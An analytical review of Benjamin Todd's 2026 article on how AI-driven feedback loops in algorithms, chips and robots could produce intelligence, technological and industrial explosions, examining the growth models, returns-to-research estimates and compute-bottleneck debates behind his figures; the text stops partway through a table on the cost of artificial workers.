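# Benjamin Todd on AI feedback loops and the intelligence explosion

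## What Todd argues and the terms he uses

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* (2026) is an article by Benjamin Todd about what would follow if companies built AI that could do a person's job by itself. Todd argues that such AI would start several feedback loops, which are processes whose output increases their own input, so each round is larger or faster than the last. He thinks these loops could speed up social change by 10 or even 100 times. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, published the article on 4 February 2026 and released an audio narration two days later.

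Todd founded 80,000 Hours, ran it for its first ten years and is now its president. His Substack newsletter is about how to prepare for advanced AI, and covers forecasts of when it will arrive, the economics of robots and the skills that AI will make more valuable. He also advises Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends and economics. A good part of the article's evidence comes from Epoch AI's models. The Substack version is subtitled "A primer", and Todd presents the article as a summary of other people's research from the last five years.

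### From chatbot to digital worker

Todd thinks the leading AI companies are aiming to build what he calls a digital worker, an AI that can complete open-ended tasks by itself, as an employee would. His examples of such tasks are building a company, overseeing scientific experiments and controlling military hardware. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and leaves a person to check the answer, decide what to ask next and do the rest of the job, so the person's time limits how much gets done.

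The argument depends on this step. As long as AI is a tool for human workers, adding more AI without more people helps less and less. Once AI can replace the worker, the workforce can grow as fast as compute, the computing power available for training and running AI. Todd cites an Epoch AI estimate that in 2025 OpenAI alone could have run about seven million AI workers with the abilities of GPT-5. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a post he wrote later in 2026, puts the figure for all the world's compute at about 100 million. GPT-5 was not a digital worker in Todd's sense, so these figures are estimates of how many digital workers the hardware could run if they existed.

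Todd assumes that AI capabilities continue to advance and asks what happens next. He declines to say in the article whether or when a digital worker will be ready. His argument is therefore conditional, and evidence that AI still fails at long projects is relevant to whether capabilities will advance enough, but not to whether the feedback loops would follow if they did. Todd accepts that capabilities could level off if extra compute stops improving them or if revenue falls short. AI would then resemble electric light, which changed a great deal but which nobody buys in ever larger amounts.

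Commentators disagree about how close AI has come to meeting the condition. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) reported in late September that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the backers of GovAI's paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The paper cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, according to which AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the top level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at zero. He expects people to hand over every task they can specify and keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise, so a human bottleneck will remain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections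 to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities.

Forecast dates differ accordingly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate published in late November, Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil, whose work on explosive growth Todd cites, gave 2040 as his median for full automation.

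### Three loops and three explosions

Todd describes three loops. In the algorithmic loop, AI researchers find better methods for building and running AI, so the same chips support more and better AI researchers. In the chip loop, AI earns revenue, which pays for chips that train and run more AI. In the robot loop, robotic workers build more robots and the factories and solar panels those robots need. He adds that there is "arguably" a fourth, a productivity loop, in which a growing population of AIs invents better tools that make every worker more productive.

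These loops produce three explosions. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI helps build better AI or more of it. Either of the first two loops could drive it. A technological explosion is a large speed-up of science and technology once AI does most research. An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once robots can build more robots and factories.

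The algorithmic loop is the oldest part of this. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that a machine "may be used to help in making up its own programs". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. He developed the idea in talks in 1962 and 1963, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, and published it in 1965 in the paper that gave the field the phrase "intelligence explosion". Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities would also surpass them at designing machines. He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in History of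 Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

### Why a loop need not explode

Good thought the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but a feedback loop can also die out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier. It saved researchers, including Xerox's own engineers, trips to the library, so it slightly sped up the design of the next copier. But each round added so little that the loop died out almost at once.

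It therefore matters how much each round adds compared with the one before, which is how exponential and superexponential growth differ. Suppose three quantities start at 100 and grow by 10 in the first year. The first gains 10 every year. The second gains 10% every year, which is exponential growth. The third gains 10% in the first year, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, which is superexponential growth, meaning that the percentage rate keeps rising.

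| Year | Steady | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 132 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 172 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 360 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 6,704 |

The three are hard to tell apart early on, and a rising growth rate can be misleading. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at a fairly constant 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10, so the total's growth looks superexponential partly because Anthropic had become a larger share of it.

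Todd thinks that growth has been superexponential over the very long run. By his figures, the world economy barely grew before farming, then grew by perhaps 0.1% a year, and has grown by more than 1% a year since the industrial revolution. He argues that the rate has held steady for the last century because population stopped growing in line with output, and that digital and robotic workers would restore that link.

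### The technological explosion

Todd estimates that there are about 10 million scientists in the world by extending a UNESCO count of 8.85 million full-time researchers in 2018. He writes that if the hundreds of millions of AIs that come out of an intelligence explosion were each as productive as a human scientist, the effective number of researchers would rise 100-fold and keep growing.

The multiplication gives a slightly high result. Todd's example reaches 270 million digital workers after one year and 540 million after two, or 27 and 54 times the number of human scientists. It would take another year of doubling to pass a billion. The multiplication also assumes that all of these workers do science, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse assume only that a significant fraction of AI goes into research.

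For the effect on technology Todd relies on MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think that 100 years of progress in under 10 is more likely than not. In their historical comparison, a tenfold speed-up would have fitted the Second World War into about seven months. They work with a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, represents researchers getting in each other's way, so 100 times the effort makes research only about 30 times faster. The exponent β, which they set at 2.4, represents ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out. With these values, if research effort grows 4% a year, roughly its average over the past century, technology grows 1.25% a year.

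To make progress ten times faster, effort must first jump to about 21.5 times its old level. It must then grow by 40% a year for ten years, just to keep up with the growing difficulty of new ideas. Together, these increases multiply effort by about 620. If effort climbs smoothly instead of jumping, it has to double roughly every year. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold each year for a decade once AI matches human researchers, a ten-million-fold increase in all. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress.

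Todd's hundredfold increase in effort is less than the 620-fold increase. If effort rose 100 times and then stayed there, the same equation would give a little under 80 years of progress in the first decade. A 27-fold rise would give about 50. Either would be an enormous change, but a full century of progress in a decade requires the AI workforce to keep growing, so the technological explosion depends on the algorithmic or chip loop continuing.

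An obvious objection is that research is more than thinking. Chemists need laboratories, drug trials take as long as patients take to respond, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If only the thinking multiplies, it will increasingly queue for equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow things down, and give several reasons why it would not prevent a century in a decade:

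- Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could race ahead while particle physics stood still. They admit in a note that this is not straightforward, since a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy.
- With so much cheap thinking available, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing and analysing the best experiments.
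- Developers could train AI specifically for research, which evolution never did for human brains.

They also quantify the problem by supposing that research is 70% thinking and 30% physical work and equipment, in line with the share of wages in research spending, and that the physical part does not grow at all. The initial jump in thinking would then have to be about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold. To be safe, they set the requirement higher, at a 10,000-fold rise over the decade, which is still far below the ten-million-fold rise in their conservative scenario.

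This calculation assumes that thinking can keep substituting for laboratories at the same rate however lopsided the mix becomes. That assumption is the weakest point in the estimate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede this. In a note they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, they try an alternative in which the speed of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they write that "the case no longer seems clear". The two versions give the same estimate for the effect of adding a few researchers today but very different estimates for ten million times as many, and nobody has data from near that range.

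Todd agrees that science has many other bottlenecks, but says that so many extra researchers would "almost certainly" speed it up anyway. Mathematics and philosophy could move very fast because they need no equipment. In other fields, he expects digital scientists to run into physical limits quickly, at which point robotics would become the most profitable activity. The bottleneck would therefore be an incentive to pursue the robot loop. The laboratory sciences may have to wait for the robots, which would put them on the slower of his timetables.

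Todd points to an early sign in a study by Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), which the 80,000 Hours edition cites in a note. They found that scientists who used AI published about 30% more papers in 2024 than similar scientists who did not, with no loss of quality. But more papers may not mean more progress. Narayanan observes that individual researchers have been getting more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, been slowing. He expects AI to make this worse because researchers who use the same few models will tend towards the same ideas.

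Todd reports that AI researchers see a 40–60% chance that the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct. His figure comes from a survey by Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents assessed an argument close to what Todd calls the technological explosion, that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was in the 41–60% band. When asked directly about explosive progress, the median respondent gave it a 20% chance within two years of AI that outperforms people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

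### How crazy and how fast

Todd's "10 times" corresponds to a century of progress in a decade. He does not derive the "100 times" separately, and it is hard to get from his source. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, research effort grows 25-fold each year for ten years. Their equation gives about 660 years of progress in that decade, or 66 times the normal speed, before allowing for physical bottlenecks.

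If the algorithmic loop takes hold, Todd expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's, with the chip and robot loops taking over afterwards. If it doesn't, the chip, robot and productivity loops could still bring about all three explosions over 5 to 20 years, even without AI that surpasses humans at basically every cognitive task.

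## AI that improves its own algorithms

The algorithmic loop is the fastest of Todd's loops because it needs no new chips, robots or factories. It starts with AI companies' researchers, who already use AI for much of their coding. As the models improve, Todd expects them to do the work of a junior engineer, then a mid-level engineer, and eventually a top researcher who needs little direction. He thinks AI research may be easier to automate than many other jobs because it happens entirely on computers, has clear measures of success, faces no regulatory barriers and is the work AI companies understand best.

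AI researchers would then greatly outnumber human ones. Todd estimates that fewer than 10,000 people do research on frontier AI, while existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of engineers. Alan Chan of GovAI and 21 co-authors made a similar estimate in a September 2026 paper. The compute OpenAI uses to run its models can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million researchers, though Chan and his co-authors allow for a tenfold error in either direction. They assume that an expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models. OpenAI would also have to stop serving customers to put all that compute into research.

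Todd thinks that how much these AI researchers would speed up progress depends largely on whether doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms.

### Returns to research effort

The answer depends on the returns to research effort, the number of times algorithms double in quality when the total research effort put into them doubles. The returns are 1 if quality doubles once and 2 if it doubles twice.

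If the returns are exactly 1, each doubling of quality takes twice as much research as the one before. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next one takes the same amount of time and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. Todd's threshold of "at least double" is therefore slightly too low, since the algorithms must more than double in quality for the loop to speed up.

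Chan and colleagues model this with the equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for technology as a whole. Here A is the quality of AI algorithms and E is the research effort put into them:

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

As before, λ is the gain from extra researchers and β the growing difficulty of new ideas. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A. The equation then becomes:

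growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the algorithms improve. The returns to research effort equal λ divided by β, so this is the same as saying that the returns are above 1.

Suppose λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If returns are 1.2, β is 0.83, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.17, or about 1.12. If returns are 0.7, β is 1.43, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.43), or about 0.74.

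| Returns | Growth rate after one doubling of A | Time the next doubling takes | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.12 times the old rate | 0.89 times as long | 3.2 times the old rate |
| 1.0 | unchanged | the same | unchanged |
| 0.7 | 0.74 times the old rate | 1.35 times as long | 0.05 times the old rate |

Many papers call the returns r, but they don't all define it the same way. Chan and his co-authors use r for λ ÷ β, while Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for 1 + λ − β. The difference is easy to miss because progress speeds up when r is above 1 on either definition. In the example with returns of 0.7, Ord's r would be 0.57.

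*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the returns in three areas of AI research from historical data. Its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these ranges extend below 1, so the data in those areas are compatible with a loop that fades. The paper also uses the number of people publishing in a field as a proxy for research effort, which could bias the estimates either way. MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for technology as a whole imply returns of only about 0.3, although doubling the level of all technology is a much bigger achievement than doubling the efficiency of AI software.

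Chan and his co-authors used the averages from Ho and Whitfill's work, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. They started from an estimate that better software now doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. If no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which keeps λ at or below 1. With a λ of 1 and the same returns, progress would still become ten times faster in about 23 months.

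### How large the explosion could be

A loop that speeds up could still run out of improvements early. Todd takes his estimate of the explosion's likely size from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, but wrongly dates it to March 2025. The estimate comes from Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, which Davidson and Tom Houlden published on 4 August 2025 and which Todd's own note cites. In March, Eth and Davidson (2025) had argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but Davidson later wrote that they "never addressed" how big the explosion would be.

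Davidson and Houlden's model has three main inputs:

- How much faster algorithms improve as soon as AI takes over all AI research. Their median is about eight times.
- The returns to research effort, with a median of about 1.2.
- How far algorithms can improve before they reach a limit. They guess that learning could become 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient than in the human brain.

In the model, which is four lines of code, the returns fall towards zero as the algorithms get closer to their limit. Since all three inputs are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden ran the model repeatedly with values drawn at random from their ranges and counted how often each result occurred. They concluded that the explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same time.

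Todd reports this as "most likely" three years of progress in one, and possibly as many as ten. That is roughly right, but they think progress will probably exceed three years' worth, with a 40% chance that it won't.

Much of the model's input is guesswork. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one critic complained that the model looked far more rigorous than its evidence justified. Half the inputs to one part came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and the critic saw no reason why the limit could not be thousands of times further away. Davidson agreed that the limits were "especially speculative" and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He defended the model as a way to make assumptions explicit so that others could change them. The limit matters less for Todd's three years than for the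 ten, because even the low end of the range leaves room for more than three years of progress.

Todd's single question is too narrow because the initial jump in speed also matters a great deal. Returns below 1 would rule out a lasting acceleration, but a large initial jump could still produce one extraordinary year. Suppose algorithms now improve threefold a year, AI researchers immediately make this eight times faster, and the returns are only 0.7. The loop starts to fade at once, but the equation above still gives a 38-fold improvement in the first year, more than algorithms would normally achieve in three years.

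### From 10 million workers to 270 million

Todd writes that the number of AI models a given set of chips can run has grown more than threefold a year for the past five years. In his example, three years of threefold growth would turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). The starting figure of 10 million is within the range Chan and his co-authors give for a single company.

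The threefold figure is less secure. It comes from an Epoch AI survey of training efficiency, or how much compute it takes to train a model of a given ability. The number of copies depends on how much compute it takes to run one. Todd acknowledges the difference in a note and says that many experts expect the two to improve at similar rates. Efficiency in running models may be improving faster. Chan and colleagues cite prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year for a fixed level of performance, although cheaper hardware explains part of this.

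Todd adds that the 270 million workers would also be smarter, by more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This seems to count the same gain twice. A company could use better algorithms to run 27 times as many copies of the same model, or to run the same number of copies of a larger, smarter model at the old cost, but one improvement can't provide both gains in full.

The example probably holds despite this objection, though for a reason Todd does not give. Davidson and Houlden count a year of progress as everything AI gained in a recent year, from more compute as well as better algorithms. Davidson treats ten such years as roughly ten tenfold gains in efficiency, so three years would be a 1,000-fold gain. If 27-fold of that went into extra copies, a further 37-fold gain would be left to make each copy smarter. By the same measure, the fading loop's 38-fold gain would amount to well under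 three years of progress.

This division assumes that a company can trade gains in training efficiency for gains in running efficiency, and nobody has worked out how to combine the two. Chan and his co-authors treat them as separate cases, one where every improvement goes into more copies and one where every improvement goes into smarter models. In the second case, they assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Ord points out that models of this kind usually describe an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

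### Whether experiments would hold back AI researchers

The main objection to the algorithmic loop is that the AIs doing the research would run short of compute. They would need experiments to find out which ideas work, and millions of them would share a fixed number of chips. Davidson calls this the best objection and answers it at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

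He states it with a standard formula from economics:

pace of progress = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is the amount of thinking researchers do, and today's level of each is 1. The number ρ measures how well each can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, compute limits how fast progress can go, however many researchers there are.

| ρ | Fastest possible progress with today's compute |
|---|---|
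| −1 | 2 times today's pace |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI had used a value of −0.4, which comes from a study of labour and machinery in US manufacturing. They concluded that an explosion driven by software alone would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. Economists typically estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of workers to machines varies about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. Their estimates also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Other forecasters asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company became as good as its best, and the median answer was six times faster. Davidson thinks that an unlimited supply of brilliant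 researchers could speed up progress more than tenfold even with today's chips, since they could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

The formula gives a large initial speed-up for all of these values of ρ. Going from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI ones is roughly a thousandfold increase in L. That makes progress about 5 times faster if ρ is −0.4, 10 times faster if it is −0.2, and 32 times faster if it is 0. The two sides mainly disagree about how much progress could accelerate beyond this initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden's model uses a ρ of 0, which Davidson thinks is probably a bit too high, so their 60% figure does not allow for a hard ceiling.

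Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each experiment, so the same chips can run more of them. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. In that case better algorithms would not help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data available rule out a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in step with training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments have to. Davidson answers that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly.

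This argument is weaker if the larger training runs were themselves producing the gains. In a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, one researcher explains that some inventions help much more when a company trains with more compute. In one set of experiments, a transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend held up to 10^23 calculations, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Most of this gain came from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. Researchers may therefore have credited a long series of discoveries with progress that came from using a few of them at ever larger scale. With a fixed number of chips, that source of progress would run out.

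The evidence for this is thin because the experiments used at most 10^18 calculations, and the largest figure is extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond that. The Epoch AI essayist also thinks that much recent progress came from better training data, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. AI researchers might be able to keep improving data and practice tasks without more chips.

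Another correction favours the feedback loop. Earlier estimates of the returns assumed that software efficiency improves threefold a year. The essayist's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, which would raise the estimated returns several times over. Overall, the essayist leans against an explosion but gives about a 15% chance that software efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of nearly the same outcome. Their views are closer than the tone of the debate suggests, and both think that an explosion this large will probably not happen. However, Todd's 270 million workers would require a much smaller gain.

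### The time each round takes

Todd says that few people now expect an intelligence explosion to happen overnight, because experiments and training runs take time. In a paper that Forethought published in August 2026, Ord examines how this delay affects the mathematics. When the returns are above 1, the equation given earlier leads to a vertical asymptote, a date at which the quality of algorithms becomes infinite. With returns of 1.2, for example, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take only about nine times as long as the first. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, but the asymptote affects how people imagine the explosion.

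The equation assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to develop a model before the model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one cycle the "generation time". If it is three months, the loop runs four times a year, and four finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. The same is true of any fixed minimum generation time.

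A vertical asymptote is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. If rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Shrinking from 1 year to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is too slow, because the total time grows without limit. If the rounds shrink fast enough, even a fixed gain in each round produces an asymptote.

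Superexponential growth can remain finite at every date, like the series in the earlier table that grows by 10%, then 20%, then 30%. Ord thinks generation time probably has a minimum. If so, progress would accelerate while AI shortens each generation, settle into very fast exponential growth once generations can't get any shorter, and level off as algorithms approach their limits.

Todd's argument concerns a finite speed-up, three years of progress in one, so it does not depend on an asymptote. But Ord's result makes training time important. Training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though it is unclear how much a model can be improved this way.

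### Where the dispute stands

Chan and his co-authors conclude that a software-driven explosion is consistent with the evidence, which they describe as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would start one. The co-authors include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Eth and Davidson, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's work.

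They also discuss two problems that the simple equation leaves out. First, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI research itself may escape this limit, because an AI can change code, test it and learn from the result, but in fields such as biology it may have to wait longer for feedback from the real world. Second, some research tasks may resist automation and slow down the rest. Davidson and three co-authors showed in 2026 that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks in principle, but nobody has good data on which tasks would cause them.

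Most of the missing evidence is inside AI companies. Chan and his co-authors want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, because better estimates of the returns depend on those figures. The Epoch AI essayist suggests a more direct test, limiting researchers' compute to see how much their progress slows.

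## Reinvestment in chips and robots

If better algorithms are not enough to start an explosion, AI companies can still use the revenue their AI earns to buy more chips. Todd thinks the evidence for this chip loop is stronger than for the algorithmic one. In the 80,000 Hours edition of his article, he gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run. If it could do a knowledge worker's job, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and companies would put trillions of dollars into making more.

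### Whether chips pay for more chips

A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. With twice as many chips, it can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so each copy does more. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, which Todd cites for the loop, expresses this as a formula:

output ∝ I × T^c

I is the compute that runs the model, T is the compute that trained it, and c measures how well extra training can replace extra running. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though this is very uncertain. If so, doubling both kinds of compute would quadruple output. Revenue would rise as much only if the price of AI's work stayed the same, but a large increase in AI workers would probably lower it. More training would also have to keep helping, but methods for trading one kind of compute for the other usually work over only a few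 orders of magnitude.

As evidence that the loop already works, Todd cites the growth of leading AI companies, which multiply their compute by 3–4 and their revenue by 4–5 each year. At the midpoints, revenue rises 2.3-fold each time compute doubles. But algorithms were improving too. If they became three times as efficient each year, the rate Todd uses for the algorithmic loop, then chips and algorithms together raised the companies' effective compute 10.5-fold a year, while revenue rose 4.5-fold. Doubling effective compute would then raise revenue only about 1.6-fold, and algorithms would account for nearly half of revenue growth. With the same growth in chips but no better algorithms, revenue would have grown a little over twofold a year. This split is crude because it assumes that customers pay as much for gains from algorithms as for gains from chips.

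Other figures also make Todd's comparison look less favourable. According to Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, AI companies' revenue was growing threefold a year, no faster than their compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Since a dollar buys roughly 30% more compute each year, OpenAI's compute would be growing almost fourfold a year, and its revenue has at best kept pace. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute. The remaining 1.8-fold presumably came from more efficient models and software.

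Investors also pay for many of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised about $94 billion between them by October 2025, so part of the growth in compute reflects expected revenue, not revenue already earned.

The loop could speed up even if revenue rises only 1.6-fold each time compute doubles, but each doubling of revenue would have to buy about three times as much compute. Twice the money buys twice as many chips at today's prices, so the compute each dollar buys would also have to rise about 1.5-fold.

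### Better chips and more chip factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides Todd's chip loop in two. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so existing factories produce better chips. Factories need many months to adopt the new technology and make a stock of chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories and mine the raw materials for them. A new chip factory takes years to build.

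The technology loop is therefore likely to start first, and it doesn't need robots. Forethought estimates about a 65% chance that it is strong enough to keep accelerating by itself, about 80% for the production loop, and about 90% for all three loops together, including better algorithms. Forethought calls these numbers "very rough", and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

The knowledge needed to make chips may be hard to automate. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies would have strong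 reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable AI could recover much of it by trial and error. Her answer is plausible for factories that are already running, where AI could learn alongside the staff, but the learning would take time.

Electricity is another limit. Todd notes that AI data centres use about 1% of the world's electricity. If their use doubled every year, they would need more than all of today's supply after seven years.

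### What the history of chip research shows

Todd argues that chips improve much faster than investment in them rises. He writes that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, and that doubling investment gives about five times the computing power. These figures are inconsistent, because at a fivefold gain per doubling, an 18-fold rise in investment would have made chips only about 800 times more powerful. If computing power grows as a power of investment, a million-fold gain requires an exponent of 4.8, but Todd uses 2.5.

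This is because Todd combines two measures from the same research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses the same equation as MacAskill and Moorhouse, with λ set to 1. β again measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, doubling research effort multiplies the level of technology by 2^(1/β). The paper estimates a β of 0.2 for the number of transistors on a chip, which grew 35% a year while each researcher's productivity fell 6.8% a year. Todd takes a β of 0.4 from the published version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), where it describes the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity, the amount an industry produces from a given quantity of labour, machinery and materials. Slides by Bui (2025), also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, list the two measures separately and give a different period for each.

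| Measure | Period | β | Exponent (1/β) | Long-run gain from doubling research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 | 32 times |
| Total factor productivity in semiconductors | 1975–2011 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.7 times |

Todd's "five times" is therefore the more cautious figure. The loop depends on a third measure, computing power per dollar. Forethought estimates that this has doubled about five times for each doubling of hardware research, close to the result for transistors. Forethought expects a smaller gain if only the thinking part of research increases, or as chips approach physical limits.

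Todd also wrongly describes the 18-fold rise as an increase in investment in semiconductors, when it was an increase in research effort. Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the wage of skilled workers to find how many researchers it could hire. They did not count spending on factories or chips. An AI company that doubles its chip order gets roughly twice as many chips, but the chips only improve if chipmakers do more research.

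The gains also take a long time to arrive. If the number of chip researchers doubled overnight and then kept growing at its historical rate, the equation with a β of 0.2 implies that chips would be about 1.4 times better than otherwise after one year and 7 times better after ten. The 1.5-fold improvement that the loop needs would take a little over a year of research, plus months to get new designs through the factories. The chip loop is therefore credible even on the less favourable reading of the revenue figures, but it would probably take years.

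### Workers that can be manufactured

Todd expects that without robots, the intelligence explosion would stall when extra thinking stopped being useful. At that point, everyone might have the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every small decision, and another chip would earn less than it cost to make. Robots would let AI do physical work too, including building more robots.

The economic argument starts from constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling all inputs, workers included, doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a standard equation:

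output = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

If technology stays the same, doubling both the number of workers and the stock of machines and buildings doubles output, but doubling the machines and buildings alone raises it by only 23%. Today's economy can reinvest its output in machines but can't manufacture workers, so investment runs into diminishing returns. If robots count as workers, savings can buy more workers as well as more machines.

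In their model the economy saves a share s of its output and divides it between machines and artificial workers, each costing c dollars. Growth exceeds 30% a year if:

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At a saving rate of 20%, the threshold is about $15,000 per worker. Growth is proportional to the saving rate, s, and to c^(−0.7), where c is the cost per worker, so the model also gives the growth rate at other costs.

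| Cost of one artificial worker | Annual growth at a 20% saving rate |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 40% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $25,000 | 21% |
| $115,000 | 7% |

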